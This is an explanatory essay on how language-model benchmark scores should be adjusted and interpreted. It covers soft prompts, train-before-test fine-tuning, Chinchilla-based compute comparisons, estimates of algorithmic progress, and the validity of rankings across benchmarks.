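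The experiment by Janusko and colleagues falls between the two in length. They trained 32 vectors in three passes through 9,615 rated replies, about 45 times as many examples as Erkan and colleagues used. For some models, the vectors could then replace much of the written description of what to rate and how. Adding the vectors to the description raised the agreement between the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and human ratings of bias from −0.76 to 0.75. Part of that improvement came from the model no longer giving nearly every reply one of the two lowest scores. This is partly a matter of format, but the vectors must also have carried information about the annotators' standards.

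The claim that soft prompts teach only format holds only for short training. Erkan and colleagues chose 80 steps because by then format-following had levelled off and knowledge had not increased. An evaluator using a different benchmark would have to check both again. The same number of steps may also suit some models better than others, since Lester and colleagues found that small models were much more sensitive to the prompt's length and starting values.

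### Predicting the ranking after post-training

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, turns a base model into a finished assistant. A developer may have too many candidate base models, trained on different data mixtures, to post-train them all. Erkan and colleagues therefore asked whether base models' scores with a soft prompt predict how the models will rank after post-training.

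They measured agreement by swap distance, the number of swaps between neighbouring models needed to turn one ranking into the other. Suppose three models rank A, B, C after post-training. If the other ranking is B, A, C, the swap distance is one.

| Ranking of the base models | Swaps needed to reach A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0 |
| B, A, C | B with A | 1 |
| C, A, B | C with A, then C with B | 2 |
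| C, B, A | C with B, then C with A, then B with A | 3 |

Each swap puts one pair of models in the right order, so the measure contains the same information as Kendall's τ. With s swaps and p pairs of models,

τ = 1 − 2s / p.

Base models with soft prompts predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably than base models with zero or three examples in the prompt. Soft prompts also left the smallest score gap between base models and their post-trained versions. In one ranking that Erkan describes as badly scrambled, most scores were close to zero, Ministral-14B came last, and the distance was about 11 swaps. If that ranking included all seven models, which form 21 pairs, τ was about −0.05, and a random order would average 10.5 swaps.

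Erkan warns that even the prompted rankings that came closer to the post-trained order mostly did so by accident. When several models score zero, the sorting program lists them alphabetically. In the three-model example, base models that all scored zero would be ranked A, B, C, which matches the post-trained order, for a distance of 0, only because of the models' names. Counting equal scores as ties would have avoided this.

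A partly alphabetical list is easy to beat, however, and prompting used only three examples, while the soft prompt used 640. A tougher comparison would rank the base models by knowledge accuracy before any further training, or by perplexity on fresh text. Zhang and colleagues found that this perplexity matches base models' scores after fine-tuning fairly well. The comparison also covered only seven models, and a random order of seven would come within five swaps of the right one about 7% of the time. These models may also be easier to tell apart than one company's candidates, which are often the same size and share most of their data.

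The narrow gap between base and post-trained models should be interpreted with similar care. Erkan and colleagues found that post-trained models can also gain from soft prompts, because they too lose marks for format. If only the base model gets a soft prompt, part of the gap may close because the post-trained model is still losing those marks. A fair comparison gives both models a soft prompt, much as Wang and Heckel put base models and their tuned variants through the same reinforcement learning.

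Aleph Alpha has its own use for a forecast like this, which takes little compute. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a German and English model trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and picking the wrong recipe for a run of that size would be an expensive mistake. *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the model beat every rival of its size that the company tested in its own evaluation. The month before the release, Aleph Alpha had agreed to combine with Cohere, a Canadian model developer (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Soft prompts don't obviously favour Aleph Alpha's own models, since anyone can apply them to any model with open weights. But the company sells models and so has an interest in how people test them, and a replication by a group that doesn't sell models would make the ranking result more convincing.

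### Format and the older models

The experiments show how many points a model can lose because it hasn't learned the answer format. Some developers teach the format deliberately. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S*, the training data for Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion parameters, included rephrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, meant to teach the model the test formats. A soft prompt could make competing models equally familiar with the formats, but it could not make up for any advantage from leaked test questions. In July 2026 the consortium confirmed that rephrased test questions had also got into the training data.

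But Erkan and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones and did not compare older models with newer ones. Their results make it plausible that poor formatting lowered the scores of older base models, but they don't show how much of the recency gap it explains.

Formatting in this narrow sense can explain very little on MMLU, because models did not have to write anything out and so could not lose marks by rambling or leaving out a hash mark. The cloze experiments suggest that the older models struggled with lettered options. Erkan and colleagues' knowledge accuracy also relies on the model's choice among listed options, so it may count this difficulty as missing knowledge.

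GSM8K is a more promising case, because the model has to write out its answer. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on mathematics problems, the compute needed to score above chance was still falling after 320,000 examples. If a model can learn the format from 640 examples, most of the later improvement must have come from something else, such as getting better at working through problems in steps. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different models and training methods.

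Training soft prompts for all 56 base models would directly test how much of the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K comes from knowing the answer format. At a minute and a half per model, this would take about an hour and a half per benchmark, or somewhat longer because some models are much larger than 7 billion parameters. If the lead nearly disappeared, the older models had mainly been losing points for how they formatted their answers. If most of it remained until the full fine-tuning, the newer models had learned more than the format from practice.

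## Other evidence of progress between model generations, up to 2026

After the same fine-tuning, older and newer base models with equal pretraining compute scored about equally on MMLU and GSM8K. Developers may still have made progress. The newer models tended to be small for the amount of text they were trained on, which uses training compute inefficiently, so they may have needed better data or methods to match the older models. Progress may also show up on measures that depend less on practice with exam questions, such as predicting ordinary text or completing paid work.

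### What a comparison at equal compute hides

Developers train small models on so much text because small models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The price is lower performance per unit of training compute. A formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs gives an idea of how much lower. This is the work behind the Chinchilla scaling laws:

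L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in 6ND. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training tokens.

For a fixed training budget of 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio holds even with sizeable errors in the original parameter counts. Llama 2 70B had 29 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B had 1,875.

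The constants need more care. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The paper had rounded the constants, and the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43, β = 0.3658), the predicted losses are

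Llama 2 70B: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0660 = 1.965

Llama 3 8B: 1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0316 = 2.022

The extra text lowers the newer model's loss by 0.034, but the model's smaller size raises it by 0.092. A model with a better balance of size and training text, about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens, would reach the same loss of 2.022 with 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which is 18% of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

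Yet Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B in the 56-model study, even though the older model had a nearly optimal ratio of parameters to training data. If the formula holds, Meta's newer data and methods made up for roughly a sixfold handicap in compute. A regression on compute alone does not account for this improvement.

The size of the handicap depends heavily on which constants one uses. The third row of the table uses constants that *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refit using only runs below 10²¹ operations.

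| Source of the constants | Loss, Llama 2 70B | Loss, Llama 3 8B | Compute that a well-proportioned model needs to match Llama 3 8B | Share of Llama 3 8B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.907 | 1.944 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.965 | 2.022 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 18% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.017 | 2.088 | 5.5 × 10²² | 8% |

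All three sets put the newer model behind, but they all apply the formula far outside the range of the original runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 30 times as many. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula's errors reach several per cent where model size and data are most out of proportion. The predicted difference between the two Llamas is only about 3%, so an error of that size could cancel it or double it. The formula also describes the loss on one company's text, which may not closely predict exam scores.

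One pair of models is also not enough to draw a conclusion about all 56. Some older models were also trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, including Llama 2 7B with 286. One check would be to repeat the regression with each model's predicted loss in place of its compute, which needs no new training because the parameter and token counts are public. If the newer models are on average further from the optimal ratio, the adjusted recency gap should be above zero.

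### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Economists of AI usually measure progress by how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of about 2.7 a year.

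This estimate is based on perplexity, so practice at multiple-choice questions cannot explain it, but it has other weaknesses. The statistical model treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, and one critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study after an update to the study's data.

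The historical average is also a poor guide to the difference between a 2023 model and a 2024 one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain, which adds up to a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. They trained small networks with and without particular inventions, measured how much compute each network needed to reach a given loss, and extrapolated to the budgets of 2023. They could account for a factor of 3,360:

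| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers | 352 |
| From earlier scaling rules to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 |

Transformers date from 2017, so nearly all of this progress came before even the older models in the 56-model study. Developers of small newer models then deliberately moved away from Chinchilla's balance. The remaining progress is a factor of 2.6 spread over several years. A fast historical rate of progress is therefore compatible with a recency gap near zero around November 2023.

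The extrapolation is bold, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²². Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which seems to be what developers have changed most.

Estimates from benchmarks come out higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed

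capability = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the value of additional compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k within families of Llama models that shared a training recipe. This is a sensible precaution here, because models in one family have presumably had similar practice. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

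exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The range across the three Llama families was enormous, from 1 to 50.

Practice on test tasks goes straight into b, because it raises scores without adding compute. The exponential makes the result sensitive to this. If half of the yearly rise in b came from practice, the factor would drop from 6 to

exp(0.149 / 0.168) ≈ 2.4.

Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning models to benchmarks inflates such estimates, but guesses that the effect is modest because models generalise to some extent. It estimates a gain of about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as one supporting case. That model scored much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. But the newer base models' whole lead on MMLU disappeared once older and newer models had the same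 practice, so a direct MMLU score is weak evidence of any other kind of progress.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate score ceilings, the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fitted these ceilings to earlier generations and checked them against later ones. The earlier ceilings held on four of six benchmarks, with a coverage error below 2%, but the ceiling for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

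The ceilings are for models after their developers' usual post-training, so the best earlier models had probably already trained a good deal on similar tasks. Given that, the result agrees well with train-before-test, which also removes most of newer models' lead per unit of compute. The exception for mathematics fits the small lead that newer models kept on the hardest MATH problems. The exception could reflect better reasoning or more reasoning data, and the ceilings alone don't show which.

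### Different data at the same budget

When researchers compare released models, they can't be sure what the developers changed. They can avoid this problem, at least on a small scale, by training models from scratch and varying one factor at a time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newest recipe the same effect as using 3.7 times. Together they were equivalent to 15 times the compute over six years, or about 1.57 times a year. This is well below both the factor of 44 from multiplying the two separate gains and the 2024 estimate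 from perplexity. Patel and Han suggest that many improvements only help at larger scales.

They could not compare the models by perplexity, because each was trained on different text. Instead they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. One objection is that the "better" data simply contained more material like the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of DCLM-Baseline, the winning data set in a public competition. Its makers filtered web pages by their resemblance to a popular collection of post-training data.

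Practice with lettered options probably explains little of Patel and Han's result. Their models were trained with about a thousandth of the compute at which older models began to beat chance on MMLU. Patel and Han also used the OLMES scoring standard, which takes the better of a model's lettered and cloze scores, and for models this small that would normally be the cloze score. Selection for subject matter like that of the tests could explain more of the result. The newer data sets rely on classifiers trained to pick out text that raises benchmark scores. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, and Patel and Han think this is because such text helps little with questions in ordinary English.

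In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks in the same way on each of nine data sets. Their results show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, and its last column averages the nine tests other than MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

| Training data | Tokens | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
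| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1 trillion | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 32% | 23% | 67% |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 26% | 21% | 64% |

The pretraining datasets Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae both contain a lot of instruction-like or reasoning material. After 300 billion tokens of training, a model trained on MixtureVitae scored higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on CommonsenseQA, but 5 points lower on the other tests. After a trillion tokens, a model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ led one trained on FineWeb-Edu by 20 and 37 points on the same two tests, but by only 2 on the others. The FineWeb-Edu models' scores on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, are close to what guessing would give.

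This strongly supports the objection. Most of Nemotron-CC-HQ's advantage is on two tests where familiarity with instructions raises scores, so someone who looked only at MMLU would wrongly conclude that it was vastly better. It has a smaller advantage on the other tests, so the data may also be somewhat better in general. Nezhurina and colleagues have published all their models, and none has more than 1.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning them on one set of practice questions would take little compute and would show directly how much of each data set's lead comes from practice.

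Changes to a network's design are easier to judge, because both versions can be trained on identical data. *Physics of Language Models* tested Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, adding these layers raised the MMLU score from 60.6% to 62.4% and improved the prediction of Wikipedia text. The modified network needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary one's MMLU score. Since both networks were trained on the same text in the same order, unequal practice for the test cannot explain the gain. This is real progress per unit of compute, though the gain from one such change is far smaller than the yearly factors of 6 or 10 in the benchmark estimates.

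### Paid projects and open problems

The studies above are about how efficiently developers use compute. The recent evidence is much clearer on a separate question, whether the best available models can do more than their predecessors.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project only if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

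Familiarity with a question format is unlikely to explain this rise. The tasks are not multiple choice, so agents can't gain marks by guessing, and no exact-match program rejects good work for a missing symbol. An agent that hands in an unusable design or a broken video has usually failed at the work itself. Agents could lose marks for trivial mistakes, such as saving a file in the wrong format, but avoiding them is unlikely to account for a rise of 39 points.

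Practice in a broader sense surely contributed to the rise, since developers now train agents on long tasks with tools, and some of those tasks must resemble freelance work. The rise is also weak evidence of greater efficiency, because the comparison doesn't control for training compute or for the compute an agent uses while it works, and Anthropic ran its model at high effort. The size of the rise also depends a good deal on which current model is compared. In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, though even that is eight times the best score of a year earlier.

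Some evidence of progress comes from unsolved mathematics problems, whose answers could not have leaked into training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

### Obstacles to adjusting the leading models' scores

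Outsiders can't easily find out how much of the leading models' advantage on ordinary benchmarks would survive train-before-test. The procedure changes a model's parameters, and the companies with the strongest models keep those parameters on their own servers. Some sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models a customer may train, on what data and by what method, so an evaluator could not be sure that two rivals' models had received the same training. The LM-Harmony leaderboard excludes closed models for this reason, and Wang and Heckel's 2026 experiments also used open models.

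Estimating a recency gap also requires compute figures, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI treats the missing figures as a main cause of uncertainty in its estimates and finds too little public information on post-training compute to establish any trend.

Training data is probably the hardest obstacle to applying train-before-test to agents. GSM8K's practice problems are short texts with worked solutions. A practice set for freelance work would need briefs, source files, finished professional work and a reliable way to grade each attempt. Developers pay heavily for such material. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which agents can practise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that training on proprietary task data could be difficult to correct for. A few thousand public tasks could hardly give other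 agents enough practice to match one that had already trained on a hundred thousand private tasks.

Open models allow a partial test, because some training sets for agent work are public, such as the 1,535 command-line tasks in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. An evaluator could train an older and a newer open model on the same tasks and compare them before and after. The older model might complete so few tasks at first that reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. Written demonstrations from a stronger model would avoid this problem, but they would also teach both models much about how to do the work. The evaluator would then have to decide whether the older model had caught up in ability or only in practice on such tasks.

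## What a score after fine-tuning measures

An adjusted score is a model's accuracy after a particular amount of training on a particular set of examples. People would like to infer more from it, such as what the model had learned before that training or how capable it is in general. Whether the score supports such inferences depends partly on what the training could have taught the model, which differs greatly between methods.

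| Method | Who used it | Training per model | Labelled examples | Trains on test questions? | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Most leaderboards for base models | None | About 5 | No | Answer format and perhaps a method, for that prompt only |
| Soft prompt | Erkan and colleagues | 80 steps, with the model's own parameters frozen | About 640 | No | Answer format, and more if training continues |
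| Reinforcement learning with a vote | Wang and Heckel | About 41,600 sampled answers on MATH-500 | 1 | Yes, without the answers | Answer format, and whatever the model already answers most often |
| LoRA on the benchmark's training set | Zhang and colleagues | Five passes | Up to 50,000 | No | Format, methods and some subject matter |
| Full fine-tuning | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Three passes | About 100,000 questions or 600,000 mathematics problems | No | The same, with every parameter free to change |

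### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model's score after fine-tuning reflects what it learned in pretraining if fine-tuning only shows it how to present its answers, but the score also depends on how easily the model learns if fine-tuning teaches the skill itself. Erkan and colleagues worried about this, so they kept their training very short.

An evaluator can improve a model's accuracy by prompting it, without any training. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 50 questions from each of several sources. Three solved examples in the prompt raised its accuracy by 20 to 54 points. The model's parameters stayed the same, so most of the necessary ability must already have been there. Yet at most 22% of its responses set out the reasoning in numbered steps, as the experiment required, so learning a format and gaining accuracy don't always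 go together.

A small amount of training can also teach a model something new, as well as reveal what it could already do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* tested models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose puzzles each come with a few solved examples of a hidden rule. Training a model briefly on examples given with the task made it up to six times as accurate as fine-tuned baselines, and a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 53.0% of the public validation puzzles. Because the baselines had already been fine-tuned, unfamiliarity with the format can hardly explain the difference. The model presumably learned something about each puzzle's rule from the examples.

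The practice material's similarity to the test may therefore matter more than its amount. The practice material for MMLU was mostly reading comprehension, so an older model that caught up probably already knew many of the answers. For GSM8K it was much like the test itself, so an older model that caught up may well have learned some mathematics from it.

The distinction between revealing knowledge and teaching it is also not sharp. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, the model became competent at ordinary multiple choice after 99,000 training steps, but at a negated version only after 868,000. Whether the model "knew" a fact at 100,000 steps therefore depends on what it was supposed to do with the fact. Fine-tuning on one format may make a fact usable in that format but not in others, so an adjusted score is most informative about the kind of question used in fine-tuning.

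### The level reached and the amount learned

Suppose model A scores 40 as released and model B scores 60. After the same fine-tuning, both score 70.

Guanhua Zhang, the 61-model study's lead author, describes train-before-test as showing "who learns this best, given the same starting point" (Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*). By that description, A should rank higher, because it gained 30 points to B's 10 and eliminated half of its errors while B eliminated a quarter. But train-before-test ranks the two equally because it compares their scores after training. The models also had different starting points and shared only the training.

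The amount gained would be a poor measure of learning ability anyway. B may have gained less because it had already learned the easy part before release. The adjusted score combines what a model knew before the training with what it learned from it, and no single number can separate the two. The score can still measure model potential, which Zhang and colleagues define as the level reached, but not how well a model learns or what it knew beforehand.

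Researchers who study animal minds have long faced a version of this difficulty. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts tests of animal cognition for AI agents, explains that these researchers consider an animal's previous training and familiarity with the apparatus before interpreting a success. It also notes that if developers may choose their own training tasks, and two agents learn by different algorithms on different tasks, their test scores compare each combination of algorithm and training tasks.

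Base models are packages of this sort too. Fine-tuning adds a final stage that all of them share, but their earlier training still differs. A comparison of two adjusted scores is therefore a comparison of everything that went into each model before the shared stage, including any benefit of early practice that late fine-tuning can't reproduce.

### When practice is a real ability

One could object that train-before-test removes from the comparison an advantage that users receive. If a developer adds a million worked mathematics problems to pretraining and the model gets better at mathematics, its customers benefit. They don't care whether an older model would have done as well with the same problems, because nobody trained it on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves write that training on the test task is "not a malpractice".

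The best reply to this objection is that customers benefit from the practice only if it helps with their own work. The newer models' 12-point lead on ARC Challenge disappeared when the researchers scored the same questions without lettered options. Few people answer multiple-choice questions at work, so that part of their lead was worth very little outside tests. But practice at solving mathematics problems step by step could easily help with calculating an invoice or a dosage, so the objection is much stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU.

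Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) argue that contamination, where training data includes test data, makes a benchmark score a biased estimate of how well the model handles material unlike what it trained on. Practice on similar questions is milder than seeing the test, but it should bias the score in the same direction whenever the user's work differs from the benchmark. Finding out how much of a model's lead is useful requires testing it on that work, and fine-tuning can't replace such a test.

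### Could fine-tuning flatten real differences?

Even if B is the better model, A and B might both score 70, because the practice examples can teach a model only enough to answer 70% of the questions.

Part of this problem is ordinary measurement error. If the test has 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score of 70% is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 1.4 points.

If two such scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.0 points, so equal scores are compatible with a real difference of up to 4 points in either direction. This uncertainty hardly matters if the models were 20 points apart before fine-tuning, but it is too large to tell an evaluator whether a 2-point lead is gone.

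Flattening, where fine-tuning pushes all 56 models towards the same score, is unlikely to explain the main result on MMLU. It would have shrunk the differences due to compute but left the noise, so compute would have predicted the scores less well. Instead, compute predicted the scores better after fine-tuning, and the scores remained far apart.

This reply works for large differences but not for small ones. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, benchmarks still ranked a third of the pairs differently after fine-tuning, and nobody has shown whether real differences between those models survived. An evaluator who suspects a ceiling could fine-tune both models on the same well-matched data for a harder benchmark. If B then led by 10 points, the easier test would have missed a difference between them.

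### The evaluator's choices

An evaluator who fine-tunes models must choose the data, the number of examples and the learning rate, and each choice can change the ranking. Wang and Heckel objected to supervised fine-tuning for this reason after finding that a small model's score depended heavily on the training set.

The number of examples can matter even when the data has no flaws. Suppose every 10,000 examples halve the remaining distance to 70 for both A and B.

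| Training examples | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 50,000 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who stops fine-tuning at 10,000 examples reports that B is clearly better, and one who stops at 50,000 reports a tie. Both are right about the models they tested. The tie supports the claim that practice explained B's lead, but only if further practice would make no difference to either model. The result at 10,000 is more useful to a hospital that has 10,000 cases of its own.

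Defenders of train-before-test can fairly reply that direct evaluation also involves choices. *InfiX-V1* (2026) chose the number of solved examples and the maximum response length separately for each benchmark, then used the same settings for every model. It reports that even a space at the end of the prompt can affect a base model's score. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports lower GSM8K scores for a DeepSeek reasoning model than the published ones. In a test on 100 questions, the model scored between 38% and 44% with each of three prompt formats, including DeepSeek's own. The paper attributes the shortfall to always taking the most likely next token, whereas the published tests sampled from several likely ones.

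So scores aren't neutral even without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning adds to the evaluator's choices, and the effects of the new ones can be harder to notice. In the 56-model study, for example, the learning rate first used made several newer models worse. Reporting results for several amounts of training and at least two unrelated training sets would be a good safeguard. If the order of the models stays the same throughout, the evaluator's choices probably didn't produce it.

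### Consistency and validity

The main evidence for adjusted scores in the 61-model study is that they make rankings on one benchmark carry over to another, which Zhang and colleagues call external validity. Designers of psychological and educational tests also ask about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

A measure can be perfectly consistent and have no construct validity. Ranking the 61 models alphabetically would give the same order for all 24 benchmarks, with an average Kendall's τ of 1. Fine-tuned scores contain far more information than names do, but a rise in average τ from 0.52 to 0.76 doesn't by itself establish that the scores measure capability better.

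Agreement can also improve without any adjustment for practice. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b))),

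where s is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates models. For a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model of ability 1 has an 82% chance. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the results of 102 models on Hugging Face's first leaderboard. They then gave each new model the questions that would reveal most about a model of its ability.

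They judged validity much as Zhang and colleagues did, by whether a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error in the predicted rank was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of choosing the questions. The method involves no training and doesn't correct for unequal practice. A model that has practised lettered questions answers more of them correctly, which raises its estimated ability. Agreement between benchmarks improved because the method reduced noise, partly by giving less weight to questions with wrong answer keys.

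Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning predicted their adjusted scores well, which is better evidence that those scores reflect something real about the models. Larger models do better at nearly everything, but Zhang and colleagues' detailed results for the 33 base models in this comparison suggest that size doesn't fully explain the relationship.

| τ with the score after fine-tuning | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on StackExchange |
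|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| MathQA | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Wikipedia text better predicted scores on the two common-sense tests, while StackExchange text, which comes from many technical forums, better predicted scores on the two mathematics tests. If model size explained everything, both kinds of text should predict every benchmark about equally well. With only 33 models, some of this could be chance, but it suggests that fine-tuning left some differences between models that size doesn't explain. It also suggests that a single ranking, however consistent, omits some information about which models are better at mathematics.

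Wang and Heckel also checked whether the reinforcement learning would disrupt rankings that already agreed. The rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a closely related set of mathematics problems, agreed before the training and still agreed after it.

It isn't obvious that benchmarks should rank models the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers welcome varied rankings as a sign that models have different strengths, citing the group behind HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. They reply that a developer can't release a separate model for every use and needs some general measure to aim at. They also cite an earlier paper by Zhang and Hardt that compared combining benchmarks to counting votes and found that minor changes can overturn the combined ranking when the individual rankings differ widely. These are good reasons to want agreement, but they don't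 show that the disagreement before fine-tuning failed to reflect real differences between models. A model trained mostly on mathematics and one trained mostly on novels would have different strengths, and some of those differences might disappear after enough fine-tuning on both kinds of text.

The agreement supports using adjusted scores to choose a model for fine-tuning, at least among models of very different sizes. To show that these scores measure general capability, researchers would need evidence from outside this set of tests, such as whether the scores predict how useful a model is on long or open-ended work. No study of train-before-test has provided this evidence.

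### Choosing between models A and B

| Purpose | Scores to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model as released | 40 and 60 | B is better |
| Fine-tuning on plenty of similar examples | 70 and 70 | No difference, so cost can decide |
| Measuring progress, if A is older and both used equal pretraining compute | 70 and 70 | No progress on this task beyond practice |
| Judging what someone could train the model to do | 70 and 70 | Both can reach at least 70 |

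Someone who wants to use a model right away, but for work quite different from the test, should try both models on a sample of that work. B's lead may come largely from practice that doesn't carry over.

Someone who plans to fine-tune can treat the models as equal only if there are enough training examples. With 10,000 examples and the learning rates assumed above, B would still be 10 points ahead. With 50,000, the better choice would be whichever model is cheaper to run or has the more convenient licence.

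Judging progress from A to B requires comparing their pretraining compute as well as their scores. If B had reached the same adjusted score as A with a third of the compute, it would be a real improvement in efficiency, though its direct lead of 20 points would overstate that improvement. B's developer would have used compute less efficiently than A's if B had needed three times as much to reach that score.

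Judging what a model could be trained to do matters most when a developer is about to publish its parameters, because anyone can then download and fine-tune it. A's score of 40 as released would badly understate what it can do after others fine-tune it. Even 70 is only a minimum, since someone with better data or more patience might reach a higher score. For this purpose the evaluator should train each model in whatever way works best for it, and has no reason to train both identically.
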